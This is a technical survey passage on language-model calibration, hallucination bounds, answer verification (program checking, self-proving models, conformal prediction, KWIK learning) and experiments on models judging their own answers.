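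The two-level system states a confidence of 0.9 or 0.6, but only 80% of the answers it gives 0.9 are right. Changing that 0.9 to 0.8 lowered its Brier score by 0.005. Correcting any miscalibrated figure improves the score in the same way. If every figure already equals the share of answers given that figure that are right, no replacement would lower the score further, because the Brier score is a proper loss.

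For systems that are only roughly calibrated, Błasiok and colleagues consider adjustments whose size changes gradually with the stated probability. Let $G$ be the largest reduction in squared loss that such an adjustment can achieve, and let $S$ be the smooth calibration error, which measures bias over ranges of similar forecasts. Then

$$S^2\le G\le 2S.$$

For the two-level system, $S$ is 0.05 and $G$ is 0.005, which is between the bounds of 0.0025 and 0.1. The left-hand inequality is the useful one for training. It implies that if no gradual adjustment would lower a system's squared loss by more than 0.0001, the system's smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

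A training method can still miss an adjustment that would lower the loss. Logistic regression has to fit its stated probabilities to an S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest log loss can remain miscalibrated. In an example from Błasiok and colleagues, the outcome is always 0 when an input $x$ is below −1, always 1 when $x$ is above 1, and equally likely to be either in between. The best S-curve rises through the middle, so just below $x=1$ it gives a probability above 0.5, although the true probability is 0.5. Flattening the middle would lower the loss, but logistic regression can't produce that shape.

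A deep network needs only a few extra layers to compute a gradual adjustment to its own predictions. Błasiok and colleagues prove a calibration guarantee for an idealised procedure that minimises the loss plus a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of model complexity. If such an adjustment adds at most one unit of complexity, the resulting model has a smooth calibration error of at most $\sqrt\lambda$. Their argument for real networks is informal. If such a simple adjustment could reduce the loss, training would probably have found it, or the developer would have added a layer.

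The improvement must also carry over to new data. Earlier image classifiers fitted small data sets almost perfectly, so a low loss on the training images did not mean a low loss on new ones, and their calibration was poor. Language models train on so much text that their loss on new text is nearly equal to their loss on the training text.

### From tokens to meanings

A model can word the same answer in many ways, so a calibrated probability for the next token does not by itself give the model's confidence in an answer. Asked for the capital of France, it might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, study a form of confidence that ignores wording. They sample 50 answers to the same question, group those with the same meaning, and take the share of the largest group as the model's semantic confidence.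 A model is semantically calibrated if its semantic confidence matches how often its most common answer is correct. For example, that answer should be correct on 70% of the questions where semantic confidence is 70%. Semantic confidence is not a self-report, because the model never states it.

Suppose a base model's semantic confidence is 70% on some set of questions, but its most common answer is right on only 60% of them. One could scale down every wording of that answer until together they have a probability of 60%, and scale up everything else to compensate. The average log loss per question would fall by

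$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}\approx 0.023.$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss.

They assume that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy to learn, and they argue that these adjustments are easy to learn if the model can tell, before it writes anything, how likely it is to give each answer. It needs this forecast because making "Paris" less likely means changing the probabilities of the first token. They prove that a small circuit can do this if it has such forecasts at every token, but they do not prove that pretraining finds the adjustments. The forecast does not require the model to know which answer is correct.

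This gives a way to predict calibration without labels. A base model should be calibrated if it can easily learn to forecast its own answers. This is consistent with the proof that no label-free estimate is accurate in every world, because the prediction assumes that the questions and their correct answers resemble the training data. On the day after the elections, that assumption would have failed for the system that named every town's mayor. The system could have forecast its own answers perfectly even though all of them would have been wrong.

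The experiments cover models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families and from Google. (The paper calls the Google models Gemini, but it cites Gemma, Google's open-weight family.) The four data sets are GSM8K (primary-school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models). Each model answered in a few words, in a sentence, or after writing out its reasoning (chain of thought). In total, there were more than 650 evaluations.

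| Model | Style of answer | Semantic calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Base | A few words or a sentence | Good in nearly every case |
| Base | Chain of thought | Underconfident on mathematics |
| Post-trained | A few words or a sentence | Often overconfident |
| Post-trained | Chain of thought | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Base models with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones, although they gave far fewer correct answers.

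The effect of post-training on calibration depends on the method. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. Supervised fine-tuning, which continues to minimise the log loss on example answers, did little harm. The version also trained with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair, was badly miscalibrated.

Rewarding a model for correct answers can make it overconfident. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being correct and another has a 40% chance, and the model earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it gives the two answers in those proportions, it earns $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$ points on average. If it always gives the first answer, it earns 0.6. Training on this reward therefore pushes its semantic confidence in the first answer towards 100%, even though it would be right only 60% of the time.

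With chain of thought, the model often can't tell what its final answer will be until it has done the reasoning, so the mechanism for calibration no longer applies. On GSM8K, a base model's most common answer across 50 samples was almost always correct, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples. To test the explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-on networks to predict the answers of five Qwen2.5 base models on GSM8K directly from the question. Models whose answers were easier to learn this way were better calibrated. This supports the proposed mechanism, but it is a correlation within one model family on one data set.

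### Why a good predictor of text makes things up

A model that predicts text well will also produce some false text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower bound on how much, using an unusual definition of "calibrated". Under this definition, a model is calibrated if the statements it generates with probability $z$ also have an average probability of $z$ in the kind of text it learned from.

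Suppose the training data consist of $n$ documents, and let $m$ be the number of facts that appear in exactly one of them, divided by $n$. With probability at least 99%, the share $h$ of the model's output that is false satisfies

$$h\ \ge\ m-\text{miscalibration}-300\,\frac{\text{number of facts}}{\text{number of possible falsehoods}}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}.$$

If a model is trained on a million posts about what people had for lunch, and half of them report a fact that appears nowhere else, then about half of all future posts will report facts missing from the training data. This follows from the Good–Turing estimate, a classical result in statistics. A calibrated model has to assign roughly that much probability to lunches absent from its training data. It has no way to distinguish the ones that happened from the ones that didn't, and nearly all conceivable lunches didn't happen. If there are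 100,000 possible false lunches for every true one, the lower bound on the rate at which a perfectly calibrated model generates false posts is $0.5-0.003-0.007=0.49$.

The proof assumes that the documents are independent, free of errors and limited to one fact each, and that the model writes without a prompt. It also assumes that false statements greatly outnumber true ones. The most important assumption is that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Arithmetic breaks this assumption, because a model can learn the rules and work out sums it has never seen. Facts that appear many times in the training data don't count towards $m$. Kalai and Vempala therefore find no statistical reason for models to invent references to published articles, since most articles are mentioned in many places. Models do invent them, so these errors must have another cause,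 such as limited capacity.

The theorem also does not make hallucination inevitable. A model that only repeated statements about lunches from its training data would never state a falsehood, but its miscalibration would be at least 0.49. Kalai and Vempala believe that post-training similarly reduces hallucination while worsening calibration. They cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose calibration on a multiple-choice test got worse after post-training, though they acknowledge that the test measured calibration in the usual sense, not the theorem's.

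The theorem also does not imply that a system with accurate confidence figures must state falsehoods. A model that says "I don't know" whenever someone asks about an unrecorded lunch is miscalibrated as a generator of text, because people rarely write "I don't know" in posts about lunch. But its confidence in the answers it does give can still be perfectly calibrated.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that hallucination results from innovation rather than from calibration itself. They define a model's innovation as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. The framework assumes error-free training data, so any false statement a model produces must be outside that data. A model that innovates will also hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated, because it cannot tell new truths from new falsehoods. Giving up calibration therefore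 helps only if the model also stops producing new statements. One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds becomes uninformative once the training data are large enough, which left open the possibility that more data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava rule this out, under the same assumptions, for any model that continues to innovate.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, relate hallucination to the more familiar task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. A model that gave high probability to valid statements and low probability to invalid ones could do this sorting. If the training data do not make it possible to tell valid statements from invalid ones, a model that has learned to predict the data will produce some invalid statements. The argument extends to models that answer prompts, but it explains only why base models hallucinate. Kalai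 and colleagues blame the way developers grade answers for why hallucinations persist after post-training.

### How grading rewards guessing

Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average and an abstention earns none, so a model gets the highest expected score by never abstaining. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and HLE among the well-known benchmarks scored this way. It adds that human raters, whose preferences guide much of post-training, often favour confident answers over hedged ones.

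A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points and the chance of being right is $p$, answering is worth $p-k(1-p)$ on average. This is positive only when

$$p>\frac{k}{1+k}.$$

With a penalty of 3, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 0.75. The table shows what the two-level system would score on its 100 questions.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Score if it answers everything | Score if it answers only at 0.9 |
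|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 40 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −20 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.83 | −80 | −10 |

In the last row, the system is overconfident. It would answer because its confidence of 0.9 is above the 0.83 threshold, but only 80% of those answers are correct, so it would have done better to abstain on every question.

Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards are scored. They argue that adding tests for hallucination would not help while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposes the same kind of scheme, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error. The talk's summary overstates the effect when it claims that this would eliminate hallucinations. With a penalty of 3 points per error, even a perfectly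 calibrated system should give answers that have a 20% chance of being wrong.

A fixed penalty also reveals only whether the system's confidence is above one threshold. To learn the figure itself, a grader can ask for a confidence $c$ and then draw the threshold $t$ at random between 0 and 1. If $c$ is above $t$, the answer counts, and it earns $1-t$ if correct and loses $t$ if wrong. With $z=1$ for a correct answer and $z=0$ for a wrong one, the average reward over all thresholds is

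$$\int_0^c (z-t)\,dt=cz-\tfrac12c^2=\tfrac12\bigl[z-(c-z)^2\bigr].$$

Apart from the factor of one half, this is one point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty. The point is necessary when the system chooses its answer as well as its confidence. Under the Brier penalty alone, the system could avoid any penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. With the point included, an answer with an honest confidence of $p$ earns $p-p(1-p)=p^2$ on average (before halving), so the best policy is to give the most likely answer and report its true probability.

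### Can right-or-wrong feedback teach confidence?

In *Disproving the Feasibility of Learned Confidence Calibration Under Binary Supervision*, Nair and Sinaga (2025) claim to have proved that a network trained on right-or-wrong marks cannot learn confidence that is both calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1, and varied, with a standard deviation above 0.15. Their intuition is that a correct answer gets the same mark whether the network was 60% or 90% sure of it.

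Many marks together can carry enough information to tell three or more confidence levels apart, even though a single mark carries at most one bit. The argument that one bit is too little therefore doesn't apply to training, which uses many marks. Similarly, a single coin toss carries at most one bit, but 10,000 tosses are enough to estimate the coin's chance of heads to within about one percentage point.

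Their other main argument concerns the training steps. Under a squared penalty, every correct answer pushes the confidence towards 1 with a force that ignores how likely the answer was to be correct, so they conclude that all correct answers end up with the same confidence. This leaves out the wrong answers, which push the confidence towards 0. Suppose the network is right with probability $p$ on some kind of question and states a confidence of $c$. The slope of the penalty $(c-z)^2$ is $2(c-1)$ after a correct answer and $2c$ after a wrong one, so the average slope is

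$$p\cdot 2(c-1)+(1-p)\cdot 2c=2(c-p).$$

The upward and downward pushes on the network's stated confidence $c$ balance only when $c$ equals $p$, its true probability of being right. A network that is 60% likely to be right is marked wrong four times as often as one that is 90% likely to be right, and this difference in frequency teaches it the right figure. Nair and Sinaga themselves prove this in a lemma, which states that the true probability minimises the Brier score.

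The theorem fails, for example, when the network can tell apart three equally common kinds of question, on which it is right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. With enough marks, the Brier penalty trains it to state confidences of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Its calibration error is then close to zero and the standard deviation of its confidence is 0.16, so it passes both tests.

Nair and Sinaga's own results include another example, a network trained with right-or-wrong marks on synthetic medical data, which had an ECE of 0.019 and a standard deviation of 0.202. But they report a failure rate of 100% on three sets of images, where none of the methods that act during training passed both tests. On one of these sets, the handwritten digits of MNIST, accuracy was above 99%. The variance of a perfectly calibrated system's confidence cannot exceed $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is its accuracy. At 99% accuracy, this limits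 the standard deviation to 0.10, so even a perfectly calibrated system would have failed the standard deviation test. On the other two sets, temperature scaling after training did pass. Nair and Sinaga do not count this as learning, but it also works by minimising a proper loss on labelled examples.

Marking one answer right or wrong does not show how confident the system should have been. Marking many answers shows only its average success rate on each kind of question it can tell apart. If two kinds look the same to it, it will learn the average success rate across both. Feedback also does not teach the system how much confidence to state if the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct.

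Even a suitable reward does not guarantee that a model will learn much about its own errors. The Brier penalty that Wang, Luo and colleagues used improved Qwen3-8B's calibration but not its discrimination. A model can remove most of its calibration error by learning its average success rate, which is a single number. To improve discrimination, it has to learn which questions it tends to get wrong. Training by Yax and colleagues shows that models can learn this to some extent. The one-bit limit can't be the reason these results differ, because both kinds of training depend on whether answers were right or wrong.

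## Guarantees that do not rest on the system's own word

Training can improve a model's judgement of its own errors without making it reliable. Some methods give guarantees that hold however badly a system judges itself, though each works only for some questions. Program checking and self-proving models let a user test an individual answer. Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers that usually contains the right one, and "knows what it knows" learning produces systems that abstain instead of guessing.

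### Checking an answer without redoing the work

Some answers take much less computation to check than to find. Suppose a program multiplies two $n\times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$ and returns $C$. The schoolbook method takes $n^3$ multiplications, so repeating it to check the answer would double the work. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster check in the 1970s. The user fills a column vector $r$ with zeros and ones by flipping a coin for each entry, then compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. This takes about $3n^2$ multiplications, because each of the three products is a matrix times a vector.

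If $C$ is correct, the two results always match. Suppose it has one wrong entry:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\10&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\10&9\end{pmatrix}.$$

| $r$ | $A(Br)$ | $Cr$ | Error detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | No |
| (0, 1) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | Yes |
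| (1, 1) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | Yes |

The check misses this error half the time, and it misses no other error more often. If $AB-C$ has a non-zero entry in column $j$, then changing $r_j$ from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, so the difference can be zero for at most one of the two values of $r_j$. With $k$ independent vectors, the chance of missing an error is at most $2^{-k}$. For matrices with 1,000 rows, 20 checks take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for recomputing the product, and they miss an error less than one time in a million.

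The guarantee requires no labels and no assumptions about the program. The probability comes entirely from the user's coin flips, so the guarantee holds for every pair of matrices. But the program must not have access to the flips in advance, or it could return a wrong $C$ that passes the check.

*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) develops this idea into a general theory. Its checkers can also run the program on further inputs. Suppose a program reports that two networks, $G$ and $H$, have different shapes, so that no relabelling of the nodes turns one into the other. The checker picks one of them by a coin flip hidden from the program, shuffles its labels and runs the program to test whether the result has the same shape as $G$. If the report is correct, a program that is always right answers "yes" for $G$ and "no" for $H$. If the two networks actually have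 the same shape, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which one was picked, so the program can give the expected answer only half the time. The probability that a false report passes 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

Kato's certificates also test for contradictions between a system's answers, but those answers can be consistent and still wrong. Here, the random shuffling ensures that a false claim of this kind almost always leads to a contradiction.

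Many tasks have no known check of this sort. It is easy to confirm that a delivery route visits every address, for example, but much harder to confirm that no shorter route exists.

### Models that prove their answers

Where the answer alone is hard to check, a system can supply a proof with it. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train models to convince a verifier, which is a fixed, efficient program that someone has written for one task. The verifier may question the model over several rounds before it accepts or rejects the answer. It must be sound, which means that for every input $x$, every wrong answer $y$ and every prover $P$,

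$$\Pr[\text{the verifier accepts } y \text{ after questioning } P]\le s.$$

"Every prover" includes one that is trying to deceive the verifier, has unlimited computing power and knows the verifier's code. The small number $s$ is the soundness error.

The error rate among accepted answers can be much higher than $s$. Suppose $s$ is 1% and a model is right only 1% of the time. If the verifier accepts all the right answers and 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. Running the verification three times with fresh randomness lowers $s$ to one in a million, so only about one in 10,000 accepted answers is wrong.

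Soundness is a property of the verifier and holds for every input, while the model's ability to produce proofs is measured only as an average over some distribution of inputs. Amit and colleagues call a model $\beta$-self-proving if the verifier accepts its answer with probability at least $\beta$ on a random input from that distribution.

One experiment uses the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53, and the proof is the pair of coefficients 1 and −1. The verifier checks that $1\times212-1\times159=53$ and that 53 divides both numbers. No wrong answer can pass both checks, so the soundness error is zero. For example, 1 divides both numbers, but every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53, so no integer coefficients give 1. And 106 equals $2\times212-2\times159$, but it does not divide 159.

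Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer, with 6.3 million parameters, in two main ways. In transcript learning, the model imitates proofs that the verifier accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it produces its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts. The second method requires a model that already succeeds some of the time. The researchers also tried adding intermediate calculation steps to the transcripts.

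| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None attempted |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

(The paper's text gives 79.3% for verifier feedback.) The feedback run took over a month on one graphics processor, while each run with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes.

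Rejection is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. The verifier rejected 39.7% of the answers from the model trained on plain transcripts, but only 1.2% of that model's answers were incorrect. About 97% of the rejected answers were therefore correct but lacked a valid proof.

Amit and colleagues prove that transcript learning succeeds under assumptions that include a concavity condition, which neural networks generally don't meet. They don't prove a similar result for verifier feedback. Training may therefore produce a model that fails to convince the verifier, but soundness still holds, because even a badly trained model cannot get the verifier to accept a wrong answer.

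They count reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common practice, as an implementation of their feedback method. But users of a model trained this way have no proof that its answers are correct unless a sound verifier also checks those answers after deployment.

### The price of a sound verifier

Interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, but producing the proof may take far more computation than finding the answer. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) describes a system for proving that a set of logical conditions cannot all hold. Its verifier ran several orders of magnitude faster than an ordinary proof checker, but the provers' overhead was about 150 times the running time of an ordinary solver.

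The classical theory also requires a precise mathematical definition of the computation. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers computations that consult an outside source, such as human judgement or the web. Other researchers had already proved that no efficient interactive proof covers all such computations, because the result may depend on every reply from the source being right. Chen and colleagues construct proofs for computations that are robust, meaning that changing a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the replies never changes the result. In their most efficient protocol, the verifier spot-checks on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ replies.

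The paper's opening example is a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. This computation is not robust, since a single bad passage changes the verdict. Taking a majority vote among several people on each passage does not solve the problem. With 1,000 passages and five people per passage, three changed replies out of 5,000 can reverse the verdict, so $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.0006. The verifier would then need around 1,700 replies, ignoring constant factors, which is more than one per passage. The method would better suit a weaker claim, such as one about the share of passages that are correct.

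Chen and colleagues present their work as an alternative to debate, in which two AI models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Debate can handle outside sources, but it assumes that the two models are equally capable and that one of them is truthful.

When nobody can write a sound verifier, some researchers use a language model or a person instead. *Trust but Verify* (2026) claims no formal soundness for this arrangement, because a language model working near the limit of its competence may miss a flawed argument or reject a good one. More rounds of questioning may not help. If a verifier overlooks a false claim half the time and its mistakes are independent, ten rounds reduce the chance of accepting the claim to about one in 1,000. But if the mistake comes from a misconception, the verifier may repeat it in all ten rounds.

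Someone must also establish that the verifier is sound. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) notes that an error in a verifier could cause it to certify itself as correct, so self-certification isn't enough. Amit and colleagues instead rely on a human proof about a simple program.

### Sets of answers that contain the truth 90% of the time

Conformal prediction needs labels instead of a verifier. It turns a system's scores into a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The common version, split conformal prediction, uses labelled examples that the system did not train on (Barber, Candès and colleagues, *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, 2019).

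Suppose a system assigns probabilities to the four options of a multiple-choice question. Define the score of an option as one minus its probability, so a high score means that the system considers the option unlikely. On nine labelled questions, the correct options have these scores:

$$0.03,\ 0.05,\ 0.08,\ 0.10,\ 0.15,\ 0.22,\ 0.35,\ 0.48,\ 0.72.$$

With $n$ labelled questions and a target of 90%, the threshold is the score in position $0.9(n+1)$ counting from the smallest, with the position rounded up. For $n=9$ that is position 9, so the threshold is 0.72. The answer set for a new question contains every option with a score of at most 0.72, which means a probability of at least 0.28.

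| Question | Option A | Option B | Option C | Option D | Answer set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | A |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.08 | A, B |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.03 | A, B, C |

The set misses the correct option only if that option's score is higher than all nine earlier scores. If the ten questions are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order, each of the ten scores is equally likely to be the highest. The new score is highest with probability 1/10 (ignoring ties), so the set contains the correct option with probability 9/10.

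The guarantee holds however poor the system's probabilities are. A system that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 would have a threshold of 0.75 and always return all four, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless as an answer. For numerical predictions, such as how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, the score is the distance between prediction and outcome, and the set is an interval around the prediction.

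The 90% is an average over both the choice of labelled questions and the new questions. With nine labels, there is a 13% chance that the threshold covers fewer than 80% of new questions. With 999 labels, coverage is between about 88% and 92% in 95% of cases.

Unlike random draws from a fixed population, questions from before and after a change in the facts are not exchangeable. If the system that named every town's mayor had set its threshold before the elections, its answer sets could have missed the new mayor in every town.

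### Why the guarantee cannot cover every individual input

Patients want to know about their own cases, and average coverage can hide large differences between them. If a tenth of patients are under 25, a method's intervals could miss the true outcome for all of them, contain it for everyone else and still achieve 90% coverage. Conditional coverage is stronger because it requires the interval to contain the outcome with 90% probability for every patient, given that patient's exact characteristics.

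No useful method can guarantee this without further assumptions. Suppose the characteristics include continuous measurements, so that no two patients are exactly alike, and a new patient arrives with characteristics $x$. Suppose also that a second world matches the real one, except that patients extremely close to $x$ all have some quite different outcome $y$. If such patients are rare enough, the labelled data will almost certainly include none of them, and the method will produce the same interval in both worlds. For the guarantee to hold in the second world, the interval must contain $y$ with probability of about 90%. The same argument applies to every possible $y$, however large, so the interval's expected length must be infinite.

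The corresponding theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also covers non-numerical outcomes. With four options, each would have to appear in the set at least 90% of the time whether or not it was correct, so the set would contain at least 3.6 options on average. The argument does not apply when the exact same input keeps recurring, because the labelled data can then include it.

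Barber and colleagues considered relaxing the requirement to 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. An ordinary conformal method set to 99.5% achieves this, because if it misses 0.5% of all patients, it misses at most 5% of any tenth of them. The resulting intervals are very wide, however, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can make them much narrower, because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of patients who have nothing in common. A hospital that names a few groups in advance, such as age bands, can set a separate threshold for each one if it has enough labels in each.

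### Systems that know what they know

Another approach lets a system abstain to avoid wrong answers, but limits how often it can do so. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define a learner that knows a class of possible rules but not which one is true. An adversary chooses the true rule and every question. The learner either answers or says "I don't know", in which case it observes the outcome. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all its answers must be within $\epsilon$ of the truth, and the number of abstentions must stay below a fixed bound. By contrast, the AI in the consistent reasoning paradox might abstain on a question forever.

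The simplest such learner keeps a list of all the rules that fit its observations and answers only when those rules agree. Li and colleagues illustrate it with a bar where a fight breaks out whenever one patron, the instigator, is present without another, the peacemaker. With three patrons, Ann, Ben and Cal, there are six possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker.

1. Ann and Ben come in. Some pairs imply a fight and others don't, so the learner abstains. A fight breaks out, so the instigator is Ann or Ben and the peacemaker is Cal.
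2. Ann and Cal come in. Both remaining pairs imply that there will be no fight, so the learner predicts peace, although it still doesn't know who the instigator is.
3. Ann comes in alone. The two pairs disagree, so the learner abstains, and the outcome identifies the instigator.

Each abstention eliminates at least one rule, so a class of $N$ rules allows at most $N-1$ abstentions. With 20 patrons there are 380 rules, and so at most 379 abstentions, even though more than a million groups are possible.

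The learner can also handle chance. To learn a coin's probability of heads to within $\epsilon$, it abstains for

$$\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

tosses, or 738 when both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are 0.05.

For some classes of rules, a learner that must avoid all errors may have to abstain extremely often. Suppose an alarm sounds only when every condition in some unknown subset of $n$ conditions holds. A learner that guesses "no alarm" when unsure makes at most $n+1$ mistakes. A learner that must never guess wrong can need on the order of $2^{n/2}$ abstentions, or about a billion for 60 conditions.

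The guarantee also fails if the true rule is outside the class. Suppose there is no peacemaker in the bar and Ann and Ben fight whenever they meet. After the first evening, the learner is certain that Cal is a peacemaker. If all three then come in, it wrongly predicts peace. Li and colleagues leave this problem open. It makes the method hard to apply to a general-purpose language model, because nobody can list a manageable class of rules that is sure to contain one that correctly answers every question people ask.

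### Questions that remain uncovered

| Method | What it requires | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Program checking | A task with a known fast check | A wrong answer passes $k$ checks with probability at most $2^{-k}$ |
| Self-proving models | A sound verifier and a model trained to convince it | A wrong answer passes with probability at most $s$, whatever system produced it |
| Conformal prediction | Labelled questions that are exchangeable with new ones | The answer set contains the truth 90% of the time, on average over questions |
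| "Knows what it knows" learning | A known class that contains the true rule, and feedback after each abstention | With probability $1-\delta$, every answer is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, and abstentions are limited |

These requirements exclude many of the questions for which people most want a guarantee. There is no short proof of whether a particular patient would do better with surgery, and nobody will observe the outcome of the treatment the patient doesn't have. It may take decades to find out whether a new treaty will hold, and there may be no set of past treaties with which it is exchangeable. There may never be a reliable label for the motives of a historical figure.

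Formal proofs also have limits in subjects that seem to suit them, such as programming. A verifier can prove that software meets a written specification, but that proof does not show whether the specification includes everything the customer wanted.

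## Experiments on what language models know about themselves

When no verifier or conformal method fits a question, a user may have only the model's own judgement to rely on. Some experiments test whether a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its incorrect ones. Others test whether a model has any information about itself that an outside observer couldn't work out equally well.

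### Asking a model to mark its own answer

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and co-authors asked language models questions, then showed them their own answers and asked whether each was true. They found that the probability a model gave to "True", which they called P(True), often helped predict whether the answer was correct.

P(True) requires a second run of the model, so it is worth using only if it beats the probabilities from the first run. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested whether it does on five open-weight models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA.

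Phalod computed the log-probability of each option, rather than having the models write out answers, and took the option with the highest score as the model's answer. Because options differ in length, Phalod calculated the score both as an average per token and as a sum over all tokens. The confidence was the top option's probability after converting the scores to probabilities over the options. For self-verification, the model judged whether the option with the highest average score was correct. The table gives the AUROC of each signal.

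| Model | ARC: average | ARC: self-verification | ARC: sum | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: self-verification | TruthfulQA: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
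| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

On ARC-Challenge, Qwen-7B's AUROC was 0.33 higher with self-verification than with the average score (95% interval 0.29 to 0.37), but the average score was barely better than chance. Self-verification beat the sum by 0.13. On TruthfulQA, the sum beat self-verification for all five models, and the sum doesn't need a second run.

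If Qwen-7B abstained on the half of the ARC questions on which it was least confident, its error rate on the rest would be 12% with self-verification as the confidence signal, 15% with the sum and 36% with the average. On TruthfulQA, the rates would be 35%, 26% and 39%. These rates partly reflect the quality of the answers, because the sum sometimes picks a different option from the average. This probably explains why Phi-2 made fewer errors on ARC with the sum than with self-verification (25% against 27%), although self-verification had the higher AUROC.

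Phalod compares Qwen-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B to argue that size alone does not make a model good at checking itself. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the DeepSeek model is a reasoning model and the test did not let it reason. It also got only 28% of the ARC questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

TinyLlama's AUROC of 0.363 on TruthfulQA is well below chance, so its self-verification tended to rank its wrong answers above its right ones. Reversing the ranking would give 0.637, but a user would need labels to discover that the ranking was backwards. Phalod suggests that self-verification may detect fragile reasoning but miss misconceptions, while acknowledging that the two benchmarks also differ in other ways. Rewording the verification prompt raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620.

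### Stated confidence and agreement between samples

Users of commercial models often can't see token probabilities, but they can ask for a confidence figure or ask the same question several times. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods in September 2026 on 100 TriviaQA questions, using DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers dropped one question because its answer was disputed.

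| Signal | DeepSeek Flash: AUROC | DeepSeek Flash: ECE | Claude Sonnet 5: AUROC | Claude Sonnet 5: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.937 | 0.048 |
| P(True), stated in a second call | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.959 | 0.075 |
| Agreement with three further answers | 0.765 | 0.064 | 0.790 | 0.144 |

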